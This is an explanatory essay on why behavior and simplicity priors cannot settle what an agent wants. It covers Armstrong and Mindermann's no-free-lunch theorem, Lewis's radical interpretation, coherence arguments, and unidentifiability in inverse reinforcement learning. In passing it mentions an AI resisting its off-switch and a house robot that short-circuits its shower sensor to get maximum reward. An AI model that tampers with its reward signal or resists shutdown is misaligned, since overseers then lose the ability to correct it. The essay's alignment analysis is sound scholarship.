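# Why neither behavior nor simplicity settles what an agent wants: no-free-lunch results and the eligibility of desires

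## What does it mean to infer a goal from behavior?

Inferring a goal from behavior means using what an agent does to work out what it wants. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. People do this all day, economists have a theory of it (revealed preference, which derives people's preferences from their choices), and computer scientists have tried to automate it. The inference is difficult because behavior depends both on what the agent wants and on how well it goes about getting it, and an observer sees only the combined result.

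A woman at dinner goes on eating after she is full. Maybe she wants to, because the food is good enough to be worth a heavy stomach. Or maybe she wants to stop and fails. A friend who took her plate away would be doing her a favor only in the second case, but her behavior is the same in both. According to the theory of revealed preference, she wants to keep eating, because the theory assumes that people choose rationally. That assumption is often a decent approximation, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) warns against taking it too far, since people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

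Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could infer an agent's goal without assuming that the agent is rational. They concluded that behavior alone cannot single out the goal, because any goal fits any behavior given a suitable pattern of error, and that even a preference for the simplest explanation does not help. David Lewis had earlier raised a related question in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which asked what makes it true that a person has the beliefs and desires he has. He later added that some contents are more eligible than others, meaning better suited to be what anyone thinks or wants. He used eligibility to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well, which are the kind of ties Armstrong and Mindermann found.

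### Policies, rewards and planners

Five terms make the problem precise. A *state* is a situation the agent may be in, and an *action* is something it can do there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states that never arise. A *reward function* scores each action in each state and formally represents what the agent wants. A *planner* is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything that affects how the agent acts on what it wants, including skill, foresight, false beliefs, habits, and mistakes.

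In symbols, let S be the set of states and A the set of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann then define:

- a policy as a function π: S → A;
- a reward function as R: S × A → [−1, 1], so that every score lies between −1 and 1;
- a planner as p: 𝓡 → Π, where 𝓡 is the set of all reward functions and Π the set of all policies.

A planner and a reward function form a *compatible pair* if p(R) = π, that is, if an agent with this goal and this way of pursuing it would do exactly what the observed agent does. A planner has to return a policy for every reward function, including those the agent doesn't have, so it also describes how the woman at dinner would act if she wanted other things.

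Suppose, to keep it small, that she can be in two states, hungry and full, and that she can eat or stop in each. There are four possible policies, and hers is to eat in both states. The two everyday accounts of her look like this:

| Account | Hungry: eat | Hungry: stop | Full: eat | Full: stop | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to go on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
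| She wants to stop and fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest score when hungry; eats when full, whatever the scores |

The numbers are her rewards. Each row yields the policy "eat, eat", so both pairs are compatible with it. Real agents need far more than two states, and their actions depend on their past, but the formalism still applies because a state can include the whole history up to that moment.

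Longer observation would not settle the matter. Suppose she puts the biscuits on a high shelf before her guests arrive, or says on the way home that she wishes she had stopped. In ordinary life such facts persuade us, and they probably should. But the hiding and the remark are also actions she takes in particular states, so the policy already includes them, and any account of her has to interpret them along with the eating. Someone who treats the hiding as her considered choice and the eating as a lapse has already judged which of her acts reveal her aims. A rival can treat the hiding as the lapse, caused by a moment of worry about what the guests will think, and fit the same facts.

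This is why Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the complete policy. Real observation could never provide all of it, because the policy covers situations that never occur. The observer can then predict every action in every state and would learn nothing more by watching, but still doesn't know which compatible pair is the right one.

### Putting a number on simplicity

Occam's razor is the traditional advice to choose the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well. Applying it requires a measure of simplicity, and the most general one that Armstrong and Mindermann know of is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs a description of x.

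A short program can print a million-bit string that repeats 01 half a million times. It needs an instruction to repeat, the block 01, and the number 500,000, which takes 19 bits to write down, so a few hundred bits should be enough in most languages. The description of such a string grows only with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes, so doubling the string adds about one bit. But if a million-bit string records tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it, because the program has to contain the tosses. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 programs with fewer than n bits, so at least one string of every length can't be compressed, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

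A planner, a reward function, or a pair of the two also has a Kolmogorov complexity once it is written as code. No algorithm can compute this complexity for every string, so it is mainly useful for arguing about which explanations are simpler.

A prior is the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A *simplicity prior* gives more complex hypotheses lower probability, typically in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's complexity in bits. This is the probability of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. An explanation with a complexity of 100 bits therefore starts out 1,024 times as probable as one with 110 bits.

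Evidence can normally overturn a head start like that, but here every compatible pair predicts the observed policy with certainty, so the observations don't change the prior odds between any two of them. If the prior favors one pair over another by 1,024 to 1, those are still the odds when the observer knows the whole policy.

K depends on the programming language, though, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two ordinary general-purpose languages L₁ and L₂ there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

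|K_L₁(x) − K_L₂(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for Python written in LISP. Adding this interpreter to the front of any Python program turns it into a LISP program, so the LISP complexity of a string exceeds its Python complexity by at most about the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for LISP written in Python gives the bound in the opposite direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the same two languages as an example, and adds that the constant in these bounds may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough.

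Andrei Kolmogorov supposed that for "reasonable" languages the constant c would be in the hundreds of bits, not the tens of thousands, in a remark that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. As *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out, any string, even a random-looking one, has a short description in some language, because a language can be designed around it. A constant that is harmless for long strings can also change which of two explanations counts as simpler. If c = 100, two explanations whose complexities differ by less than 200 bits may swap places when the language changes, and under a 2^(−K) prior, 200 bits corresponds to a factor of about 10^60 in probability.

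### The problem of Karl

Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the condition of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what depends causally on what. This knower must work out from these facts alone what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than proposing a method of investigation.

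Lewis's answer is at least roughly a form of interpretationism, the view that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation assigns to it. A large part of what makes an interpretation good is *charity* in the broad sense, which means making the agent by and large reasonable in thought, action and aims. Lewis divided this demand between two principles. His Rationalization Principle asks for beliefs and desires that give Karl, the agent being interpreted, good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, the interpreter should assign him beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Lewis's Principle of Charity is narrower than charity in the broad sense. It asks for the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have by the interpreter's lights, with allowances for his evidence and training. For example, an interpreter who loves raw eel should allow that Karl may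 never have learned to like it.

These principles conflict in the dinner-table case. Rationalization favors attributing a desire to go on eating, since that makes sense of the eating. Charity may well favor attributing a desire to stop, since most interpreters would rather not feel ill. Lewis allowed for such conflicts, and suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. No interpretation of the thief satisfies every principle, several compromises do about equally well, and to that extent there is no fact about which desires the thief has. But Lewis did not accept that two conflicting interpretations of a person's attitudes could both satisfy every principle perfectly. He wrote that a proof of that would only show that nobody had yet found all the principles.

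Edward Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the interpretationist label fits Lewis only loosely, because Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behavior, and came to regard his 1974 paper as "too behaviouristic". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also shifted the target of interpretation from Karl alone to Karl's kind. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. If a hardware state stores a certain number in that model, a defective unit in the same state stores that number too, even though the defect keeps the state from playing its usual role. Likewise, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to desiring fame in people generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would leave that desire out. The woman at dinner could also want to stop because she is in the state that amounts to wanting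 to stop in people generally.

### Finding the goal and what makes it the goal

Engineers want to infer goals from behavior so that they can build machines that help. A reinforcement learning algorithm takes a reward function and produces behavior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse process, which infers a reward function from behavior. Copying the behavior would be easier, but a machine that had learned only the woman's policy would go on filling her plate. Even when an agent never errs, too many reward functions fit its behavior to identify the right one. A function that scores every action zero always fits, because no action then scores higher than the one the agent took.

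The engineer asks how to find an agent's goal, while Lewis asked what makes it the agent's goal. Both questions involve data, a set of candidate interpretations, and constraints that ought to pick one of them. For Armstrong and Mindermann, the data are the policy and the candidates are pairs (p, R). For Lewis, the data are the physical facts about Karl and the candidates are whole systems of belief and desire. The match is imperfect, because a false belief is part of the planner in the engineers' scheme, whereas Lewis ascribes it separately. Both also grant the observer all the data there could be, so any remaining doubt has to come from the constraints.

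Armstrong and Mindermann do not cite him, but when too many answers remain, they look for further constraints, much as he said he would. They call these constraints normative assumptions because they concern what counts as rational or worth wanting and cannot be learned from observation.

The two questions differ in what follows from a bad set of constraints. An engineer whose constraints select an absurd pair has built a machine that serves a goal the person doesn't have. On Lewis's view, the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct", and there is no further fact it could get wrong. So if the constraints select an absurd desire, either they are the wrong constraints or they are the reason Karl really has that desire. If several schemes tie for best, Karl's desires are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict.

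Lewis has more data to work with than a policy, which lists only actions. The physical facts about Karl include what is inside his brain, and two agents with the same policy could differ internally in ways that bear on what they want. A proof that policies do not determine goals therefore does not by itself refute Lewis. It comes closest to applying to his 1974 position, because the two principles he relied on there, as Elliott reads them, concern only Karl's evidence and behavior.

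## Does every behavior maximize some utility function?

For any policy, an observer can write down a utility function that the policy maximizes, as long as the function may depend on everything the agent has seen and done. A *utility function* scores outcomes or whole histories. Decision theorists often describe a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility, which is the average of these scores weighted by their probabilities.

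*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) disputes a case for expecting advanced AI to pursue goals. That case starts from *coherence arguments*. According to these arguments, an agent that does not maximize expected utility follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. An agent far more intelligent than people would presumably correct any lapse of this kind that people could spot, so to them it should look like an expected utility maximizer. Many people concluded that it would pursue a goal, and that even a slightly wrong goal would make it dangerous. Shah accepted that the agent would look like an expected utility maximizer, but replied that any behavior can be described that way, so the description does not imply that the agent pursues a goal.

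### The construction

Let a history h be the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and suppose the observer knows the complete policy π, which gives an action π(h) for every history. Shah defines

U(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

U gives the agent one point each time it takes the action that π would take. Over a run of T steps, no policy can earn more than T points, because no step is worth more than 1. The policy π earns exactly T, because it takes the action π(h) at every history h it reaches, so it maximizes the total. It earns T whatever the agent observes, so its expected total is T under any probabilities. A policy that has some chance of departing from π along the way has an expected total below T. Unlike the all-zero function, U therefore makes the observed behavior strictly better than any alternative.

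Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it can jerk its arm left, jerk it right or hold still, and its wiring makes it go left, right, left, whatever is happening around it. Let the utility function U give one point for each movement that matches this sequence. Of the 27 possible three-step sequences, only the robot's own scores 3 points, so the robot maximizes U, although it calculates nothing. If the motor burned out at the fourth step, an observer could extend U to award points for lying still from then on. An old nickname for this kind of function is the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

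A robot that simply twitches might move in exactly the same way as one that wants to twitch as much as possible, so long as nothing disturbs them. But if someone came at them with a hammer, the first would just keep twitching, while the second would have reason to protect its motor and perhaps to collect spare parts. Both robots maximize a utility function, but most people would say that only the second has a goal.

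The proof needs a small change if an action can end the run. Suppose π has the robot switch itself off at step 3 of a possible 10, scoring 3 points. A policy that leaves the robot on at step 3 and then keeps twitching as π prescribes loses one point but gains seven, for a total of 9. To prevent this, the observer can award no points after the first departure from π. The other policy then gets 2 points, and π again scores highest. Runs that never end don't raise this problem, though the observer has to discount later points to keep the total finite.

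Shah cites *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for this idea, which the paper offers as encouragement. Let H be the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as intended and avoids a list of known failures, such as resisting its off-switch. If H is not empty, the paper argues, a suitable reward function must exist, because one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. (This assumes that the agent can stay within H whatever the world does. Shah's version meets this assumption because its H contains the histories that follow π, and an agent can always follow π.) The paper adds that a learned model might be unable to represent such a function, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. So a reward function that produces the right behavior trivially exists, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find it. The counterpart in the planner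 formalism is R_π, a reward function that gives the policy's own actions a score of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use R_π in their argument about simplicity.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem constrains

All this may seem to conflict with the best-known theorem about expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and laid down four axioms:

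- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M in the same proportion with the same third lottery leaves the preference between them unchanged.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the first three as relatively uncontroversial and attributes most of the theorem's force to the fourth, independence, which makes preferences linear in probabilities. Without independence, an agent could still rank its options and choose consistently, but it would not have to maximize expected utility.

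Shah's construction works for every policy, even though the theorem rules out many preferences. Both results hold because a policy reveals much less about preferences than the theorem takes as given. How much it reveals depends on what counts as an outcome.

When utility depends only on states, meaning snapshots of the world at a moment, and chance plays no part, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to and only transitivity remains. For example, a robot that can stay where it is or cross between two rooms might cross at every step forever. Suppose its utility is the discounted sum of scores for the rooms it occupies. If one room scores higher, staying there is better than pacing. If the rooms score equally, pacing is no better than any other way of moving. So no utility function over states makes pacing strictly best, though a function over histories can do so by awarding a point for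 each crossing. Restricting utility functions to states therefore limits which behaviors they can make strictly best. Shah doubts that this restriction is justified, because such functions can't capture everything people care about (a runner may care whether she won by running the whole course) and because nothing guarantees that an AI system would have one.

If outcomes are whole histories, saying that an agent maximizes some utility function rules out no behavior. In a deterministic world, each choice picks one complete history over others, and an observer can always rank the chosen history above those the agent passed up. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, and the airline could claim to have exploited her,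 but she wanted the trip to Paris, which her final state leaves out.

Choices among lotteries tell an observer more, and the economist Maurice Allais devised a famous pair that shows how:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% of nothing |

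Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second. Give "nothing" a utility of 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. The first choice requires u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. The second requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. No utility function over amounts of money satisfies both, so the theorem does rule out this pair of choices.

A complete policy includes such choices, since it specifies what the agent would do if someone offered it either pair. But the offer is then part of the history, so the "nothing" at the end of the first history needn't be the same outcome as the "nothing" at the end of the second. To catch the agent in a contradiction, the observer has to treat them as the same, and the policy doesn't specify which outcomes to treat that way. To get around this, Shah considers asking how the agent would choose between two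 histories if it had plenty of time to think, but he objects that one could answer the same question about a thermostat or a rock.

### Fine individuation

The philosophers John Broome and James Dreier had already discussed this problem as a question about when to count two options as different.

Suppose the woman at dinner takes cake over fruit, cheese over cake, and fruit over cheese. Her preferences are circular if fruit counts as the same outcome in both choices. But she may explain that fruit is dull when she could have cake, while choosing it over a ripe cheese shows restraint. In that case "fruit instead of cheese" and "fruit instead of cake" are different outcomes, and she has a consistent ranking from best to worst: fruit instead of cheese, cheese, cake, fruit instead of cake.

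The same move works for people who give the usual answers to Allais's problem. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is arguably worse than ending up with nothing when that was already likely. If the first outcome has utility −r and the second has utility 0, the first choice maximizes expected utility when 0.11u₁ + 0.01r > 0.10u₅. With u₁ = 1 and u₅ = 1.2, both choices maximize expected utility for any r above 1.

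These are sensible things to say about people, but we can always say something similar, even when it isn't sensible, because any two occasions of choice differ in some way, if only in when they happen. Fine individuation therefore threatens to make the axioms trivial, as Dreier saw. To show that the woman's preferences are intransitive, an observer would need to know that she is indifferent between having fruit instead of cheese and having fruit instead of cake. She can never face that choice, so no behavior could reveal whether she is indifferent.

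Broome's remedy was to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Restraint might count as such a difference, but five minutes usually would not. Dreier's remedy was to ask the person whether she had been drawing the distinction. Both give the axioms back some content by adding to the observed choices. Broome's adds a normative assumption about which preferences are rational, much as Lewis's charity does. Dreier's takes the woman's answer at face value, although that answer, like her remark on the way home, is one more action to interpret.

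### Coherence inside the agent

Shah concluded that an observer can't infer a goal from the fact that some utility function fits an agent's behavior. Another of his examples is an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody can exploit this agent in any particular way, and it hardly seems to have preferences to exploit. It might even be intelligent, in the sense that part of it predicts the world very accurately without affecting what it does.

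Grace raises two objections to this. First, it concerns logical possibility, while people who worry about AI care about probability. Coherence might rule out no behavior and still make some behaviors much more likely than others. Second, coherence arguments apply to behavior together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. Suppose Alex, a creature that twitches on the ground, has preferences that do not favor twitching. The indicator function still fits Alex's behavior. But if Alex can notice the conflict and do something about it, Alex will stop twitching.

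Grace's more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week for the morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. Perhaps the assistant likes that exact sequence of purchases, or enjoys talking to the sales bot. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, though an observer couldn't tell this from the purchases alone. Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one is happy sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea and will probably drive off once they stop arguing.

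She expects agents that become more coherent to end up close to where they began. A creature that trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride dolphins or make some exact series of twitches. This seems plausible, though she admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is. Humans still fail Allais's test, and a creature with nothing like preferences might face no such pressure.

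Grace's reply weakens one use of Shah's argument, since an agent may be badly incoherent even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. But the reply doesn't show how to infer the agent's goal from that function, and if anything, the example of the parked cars shows how little behavior reveals about goals.

It also relies on the agent having inner preferences that one can identify separately from its behavior. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something is a preference, roughly, if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That test is behavioral, and an outcome could again be a whole history, including every twitch. She lists Richard Ngo among those who agree with Shah, and the natural reply from that side is that a purely behavioral notion of utility is empty without a better account of what preferences are. Cognitive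 science doesn't yet provide one. An observer with Lewis's data could at least look inside for the difference between the two couples, but would still need a principle for telling which inner states are desires.

### What training can add

Some defenders of the coherence arguments have replied, as recently as 2026, that realistic agents aren't drawn arbitrarily from all possible policies. Training that scores later outcomes will penalize a system for spending resources only to end up where it started, and so will remove any preference for circular histories. Evolution has presumably done much the same to animals, which mostly act as if they ranked the things they want.

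This is partly right. Another of Shah's examples is an agent whose action for each possible history is chosen at random. If it receives one bit of information per step, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible sequences of observations after 300 steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no physical memory could hold its policy. The twitching robot is easy to build, but it is unlikely because hardly anybody would want one. Shah agreed, and pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build agents and does not follow from any theorem.

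The same is true of the argument from training. It gives a reason, and perhaps often a good one, to think that an agent cares about outcomes, which is the premise the coherence arguments were missing. But someone who accepts this argument infers the agent's goal from what the training rewarded, so finding a utility function that fits the finished agent would not further support that conclusion.

### Does maximizing expected utility at least prevent bad choices?

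Even if the label "expected utility maximizer" fits everything, not every agent need really have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that the standard theorems guarantee that an agent with such preferences will never overlook a sure improvement. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems establish when preferences have an expected-utility representation, but they have no bearing on dominated strategies or exploitation. Money-pump arguments do bear on exploitation, since they try to show that an incoherent agent will trade its way to a loss, but they need further assumptions that Thornley thinks might well be false.

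In April 2026, Shuo Li described a stronger result, proved with Jingni Yang, in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*. An *act*, in Savage's sense, gives an outcome for each way the world might be. Suppose there are infinitely many of these possibilities, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

1. Savage's axioms make it possible to divide any event of positive probability into parts of any smaller probability. A single possibility has no parts, so its probability must be 0.
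2. Any finite number of possibilities together also have probability 0. All of them together have probability 1, which is consistent because Savage requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events.
3. Compare an act that yields a utility of 0 everywhere with one that yields 1/n in possibility n. The second is better in every case.
4. The first N possibilities contribute nothing to the expected difference, and in the rest the second act is better by less than 1/N. Since N can be as large as one likes, the expected difference is 0.

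So an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms is indifferent between an act and another that is certain to turn out better. When there are uncountably many possibilities, Li also needs the axiom of constructibility, an assumption from set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a closely related result, in which an act and an improved version of it have the same expected utility.

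The failure is narrow. The agent is indifferent to the improvement but does not prefer the worse act, and Li notes that this is not yet a money pump. In reply to a commenter, Li agreed that the problem disappears if probabilities must also add up over infinite sequences of events and one gives up Savage's demand that every set of possibilities have a probability. Most fields that use probability do both. Li also speculates that a utility function fitted to observed behavior might have the same flaw. This seems unlikely for any model with finitely many possibilities, because the proof doesn't apply there. The result matters mainly to people who hoped that Savage's axioms, in their full generality, would show why a rational agent must maximize expected utility.

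### What a fitted utility function is worth

Suppose an observer is unsure whether an agent has a goal, and then discovers that some utility function fits its behavior. By Shah's construction, the probability of finding such a function is 1 whether or not the agent has a goal. The discovery is therefore no evidence of a goal, and should leave the observer as unsure as before.

Behavior can be evidence for a utility function that the observer chose beforehand. Suppose someone guesses that a small robot wants to reach its charger, then sets it down in 20 different places. In each place it can turn left or right, and only one direction leads to the charger. A robot that turned at random would get all 20 right about once in a million trials, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that something steers it toward the charger. The record is evidence because the observer ruled out almost every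 utility function in advance. The simplicity of the guess helps to do that, which is why some researchers think of goal-directedness as a kind of compression. Shah makes a similar exception for an agent that contains an explicit representation of its utility function. Such a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the agent, and he expects simple utility functions to produce goal-directed behavior most of the time.

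But the robot's perfect record would look the same if it were trying to avoid the charger and took the wrong turn every time.

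## Why can behavior alone not separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the charger robot's problem arises for every agent and every goal. By their Theorem 1, for any policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half of the theorem, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for any R. The second half is that if a planner can return π, some reward function makes it do so. This is true by definition, so a policy rules out only the planners that could never produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial.

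### Sixteen goals for one diner

The dinner table example has only two states and four policies, so we can count all the possibilities. The woman can now eat or leave, and she eats in both states. If a reward function gives each of the four combinations of state and action a score of +1 or −1, there are 2^4 = 16 reward functions.

A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so it can be written as a list with 16 rows. There are 4^16 such lists, or about 4.3 billion. A planner is compatible with a reward function if the row for that function is "eat, eat". The other 15 rows can contain any policy, which leaves 4^15 planners, or about 1.1 billion. The count is the same for all 16 reward functions, including the one that favors leaving in both states.

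Suppose an observer starts by treating all planners as equally probable, and all reward functions too. Under each reward function, the probability of seeing "eat, eat" is 4^15/4^16 = 1/4. Since no reward function predicts her behavior better than any other, each keeps its initial probability of 1/16. The observer does learn a little about her planner, because he can rule out the 3^16 planners with no row that reads "eat, eat", but these are only 1% of the total.

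The intended pair, the one that matches considered human judgment, is the earlier account in which she wants to stop when full and fails. Its reward function gives +1 to eating when hungry and to leaving when full, and −1 to the other two combinations. Under its planner, she always eats when full, and she eats when hungry unless leaving scores higher. This pair produces "eat, eat", but so do about 17 billion others. Even an observer who knew her planner could not work out her goal, because the planner produces "eat, eat" for 12 of the 16 reward functions. She eats when full whatever her reward function is, so her eating when full is no evidence of what she wants.

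One could exclude from the proof any planner that ignores the reward function completely, since it hardly pursues a goal, but this would remove only one of the 4^15 planners compatible with any given reward function. A requirement strict enough to exclude the absurd planners can easily exclude ordinary human ones as well. For example, requiring the planner to respond to the scores in every state would exclude the intended planner, which ignores the scores when she is full.

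Behavior becomes informative once the observer considers some planners more probable than others. Suppose the observer gives half of the prior probability to a rational planner, which always takes the action with the higher score and eats if the scores tie, and spreads the other half evenly over all planners. The rational planner returns "eat, eat" for nine reward functions. After seeing her policy, the observer raises the probability of each of these from 6.3% to about 9.6% and lowers that of each of the other seven to about 1.9%. The intended reward function is one of the seven, so assuming rationality has led the observer to judge her actual goal less probable.

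In general, the probability of the behavior given a goal is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Behavior is the "is", and the reward function is the "ought".

The comparison with Hume fits an engineer's problem better than Lewis's. A machine that serves the woman uses her reward function as the standard for its conduct, so a designer who decides what she wants also decides what the machine ought to do. For Lewis, what she wants is one more fact about her. Hume's claim is also broader than Theorem 1, because he thought that no collection of facts could establish what ought to be done, whereas the theorem covers only the facts that a policy contains.

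### How badly could a helper do?

Suppose a machine has to act for the woman without knowing her reward function. Let σ be the machine's policy. Let V_R^σ(s) be the total reward it can expect from state s if R is her reward function, and let V*_R(s) be the most that any policy could expect. The *regret* of σ is the difference:

Reg(σ, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V_R^σ(s).

A cautious designer would want this to be small for every reward function that fits her behavior. By Theorem 1, every reward function fits it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore apply a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*:

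max_R Reg(σ, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{σ′, R} Reg(σ′, R)(s).

Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

The proof works by reversing a goal. It starts with the reward function that has the widest gap between its best and worst policies. This gap, D, is also the largest possible regret. If the machine falls x points short of the best policy, it is D − x points above the worst one. Reversing the sign of every score makes the worst policy the best, so the machine now falls D − x points short of the best policy. Since x and D − x add up to D, at least one of these shortfalls is D/2 or more.

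Suppose the machine at the dinner table decides whether the woman eats or leaves on two evenings, one when she is hungry and one when she is full. Under the intended reward function, the best total is 2 and the worst is −2, so D is 4. A machine that feeds her when she is hungry and takes her plate when she is full has a regret of 0 if that reward function is right and 4 if she wants the opposite. A machine that tosses a coin each evening never has an expected regret above 2, whichever of the 16 reward functions is hers. The coin-tossing machine is useless, yet it achieves the best guarantee that the bound allows.

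The bound describes the worst case, so a designer who is confident that the person doesn't want the opposite needn't worry much about it. That confidence is probably justified, but it comes from what the designer already believes about people, not from the person's policy.

Everitt and colleagues proved the bound for a different problem, in which a robot receives a reward signal that may be corrupt. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum signal. The robot might suspect that this signal is corrupt and bake cakes instead. But if any pattern of corruption is possible, the signal for cakes could be the corrupt one and the shower could really be that good. Every true reward function has an opposite that, with a suitable pattern of corruption, gives the robot exactly the same signals. Everitt and colleagues called the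 result unsurprising and named it a *no free lunch* theorem after a 1997 result by David Wolpert and William Macready, who showed that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained that this part was not new. Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem, and the reviewer could not see why the paper called its version analogous rather than identical. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier work was unrelated to inferring rewards. The reviewer disagreed, because an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown pattern of corruption, and advised them to emphasize their result about simplicity more. This seems fair. The bound explains why the ambiguity matters to someone building a machine, but it is not the paper's original contribution.

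Another reviewer pointed out that people usually infer rewards to copy an expert's performance. The ambiguity does little harm then, because any compatible pair reproduces the expert's behavior. It becomes a problem when a machine is supposed to do better than the expert or act in situations the expert has never faced.

### When the observer knows the planner

Some ambiguities remain even when the observer knows that the agent is perfectly rational, but they are milder, and researchers have known about them for longer. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) addresses several of them.

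Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. The scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and the scores 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 represent the same incentives, so Amin and Singh see no point in asking which are the true ones. No experiment can rule out a constant reward function, so they require a method to succeed only when the true reward function is not constant.

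Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen too little. If a rational guest always walks to the table with the cake and the wine on it, he may want either one. The observer can find out which by putting them on separate tables. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can design environments freely needs only a few to recover the reward function, up to the choice of units, provided the agent behaves optimally in each one.

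*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and define a new reward function

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, E[Φ(s′)] is the expected value of Φ at s′, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it waits. R′ adds Φ(s) in each state but subtracts the discounted value of that amount one step earlier. These terms cancel over the whole run, except for the value of Φ in the starting state, which the agent's choices can't affect. So the same policy is always best under R and R′.

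For example, a rational diner becomes full by eating and hungry by leaving. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(hungry) = 0 and Φ(full) = 1.

| Reward function | Hungry: eat | Hungry: leave | Full: eat | Full: leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under R he enjoys eating when he is hungry, while under R′ he gets no enjoyment from it but eats because he likes being full afterward. In both cases his best policy is to eat when hungry and leave when full, so nobody could tell R from R′ by watching him.

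Economists found this ambiguity when they studied choices that look partly random to an outsider. According to Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity in their model, since two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

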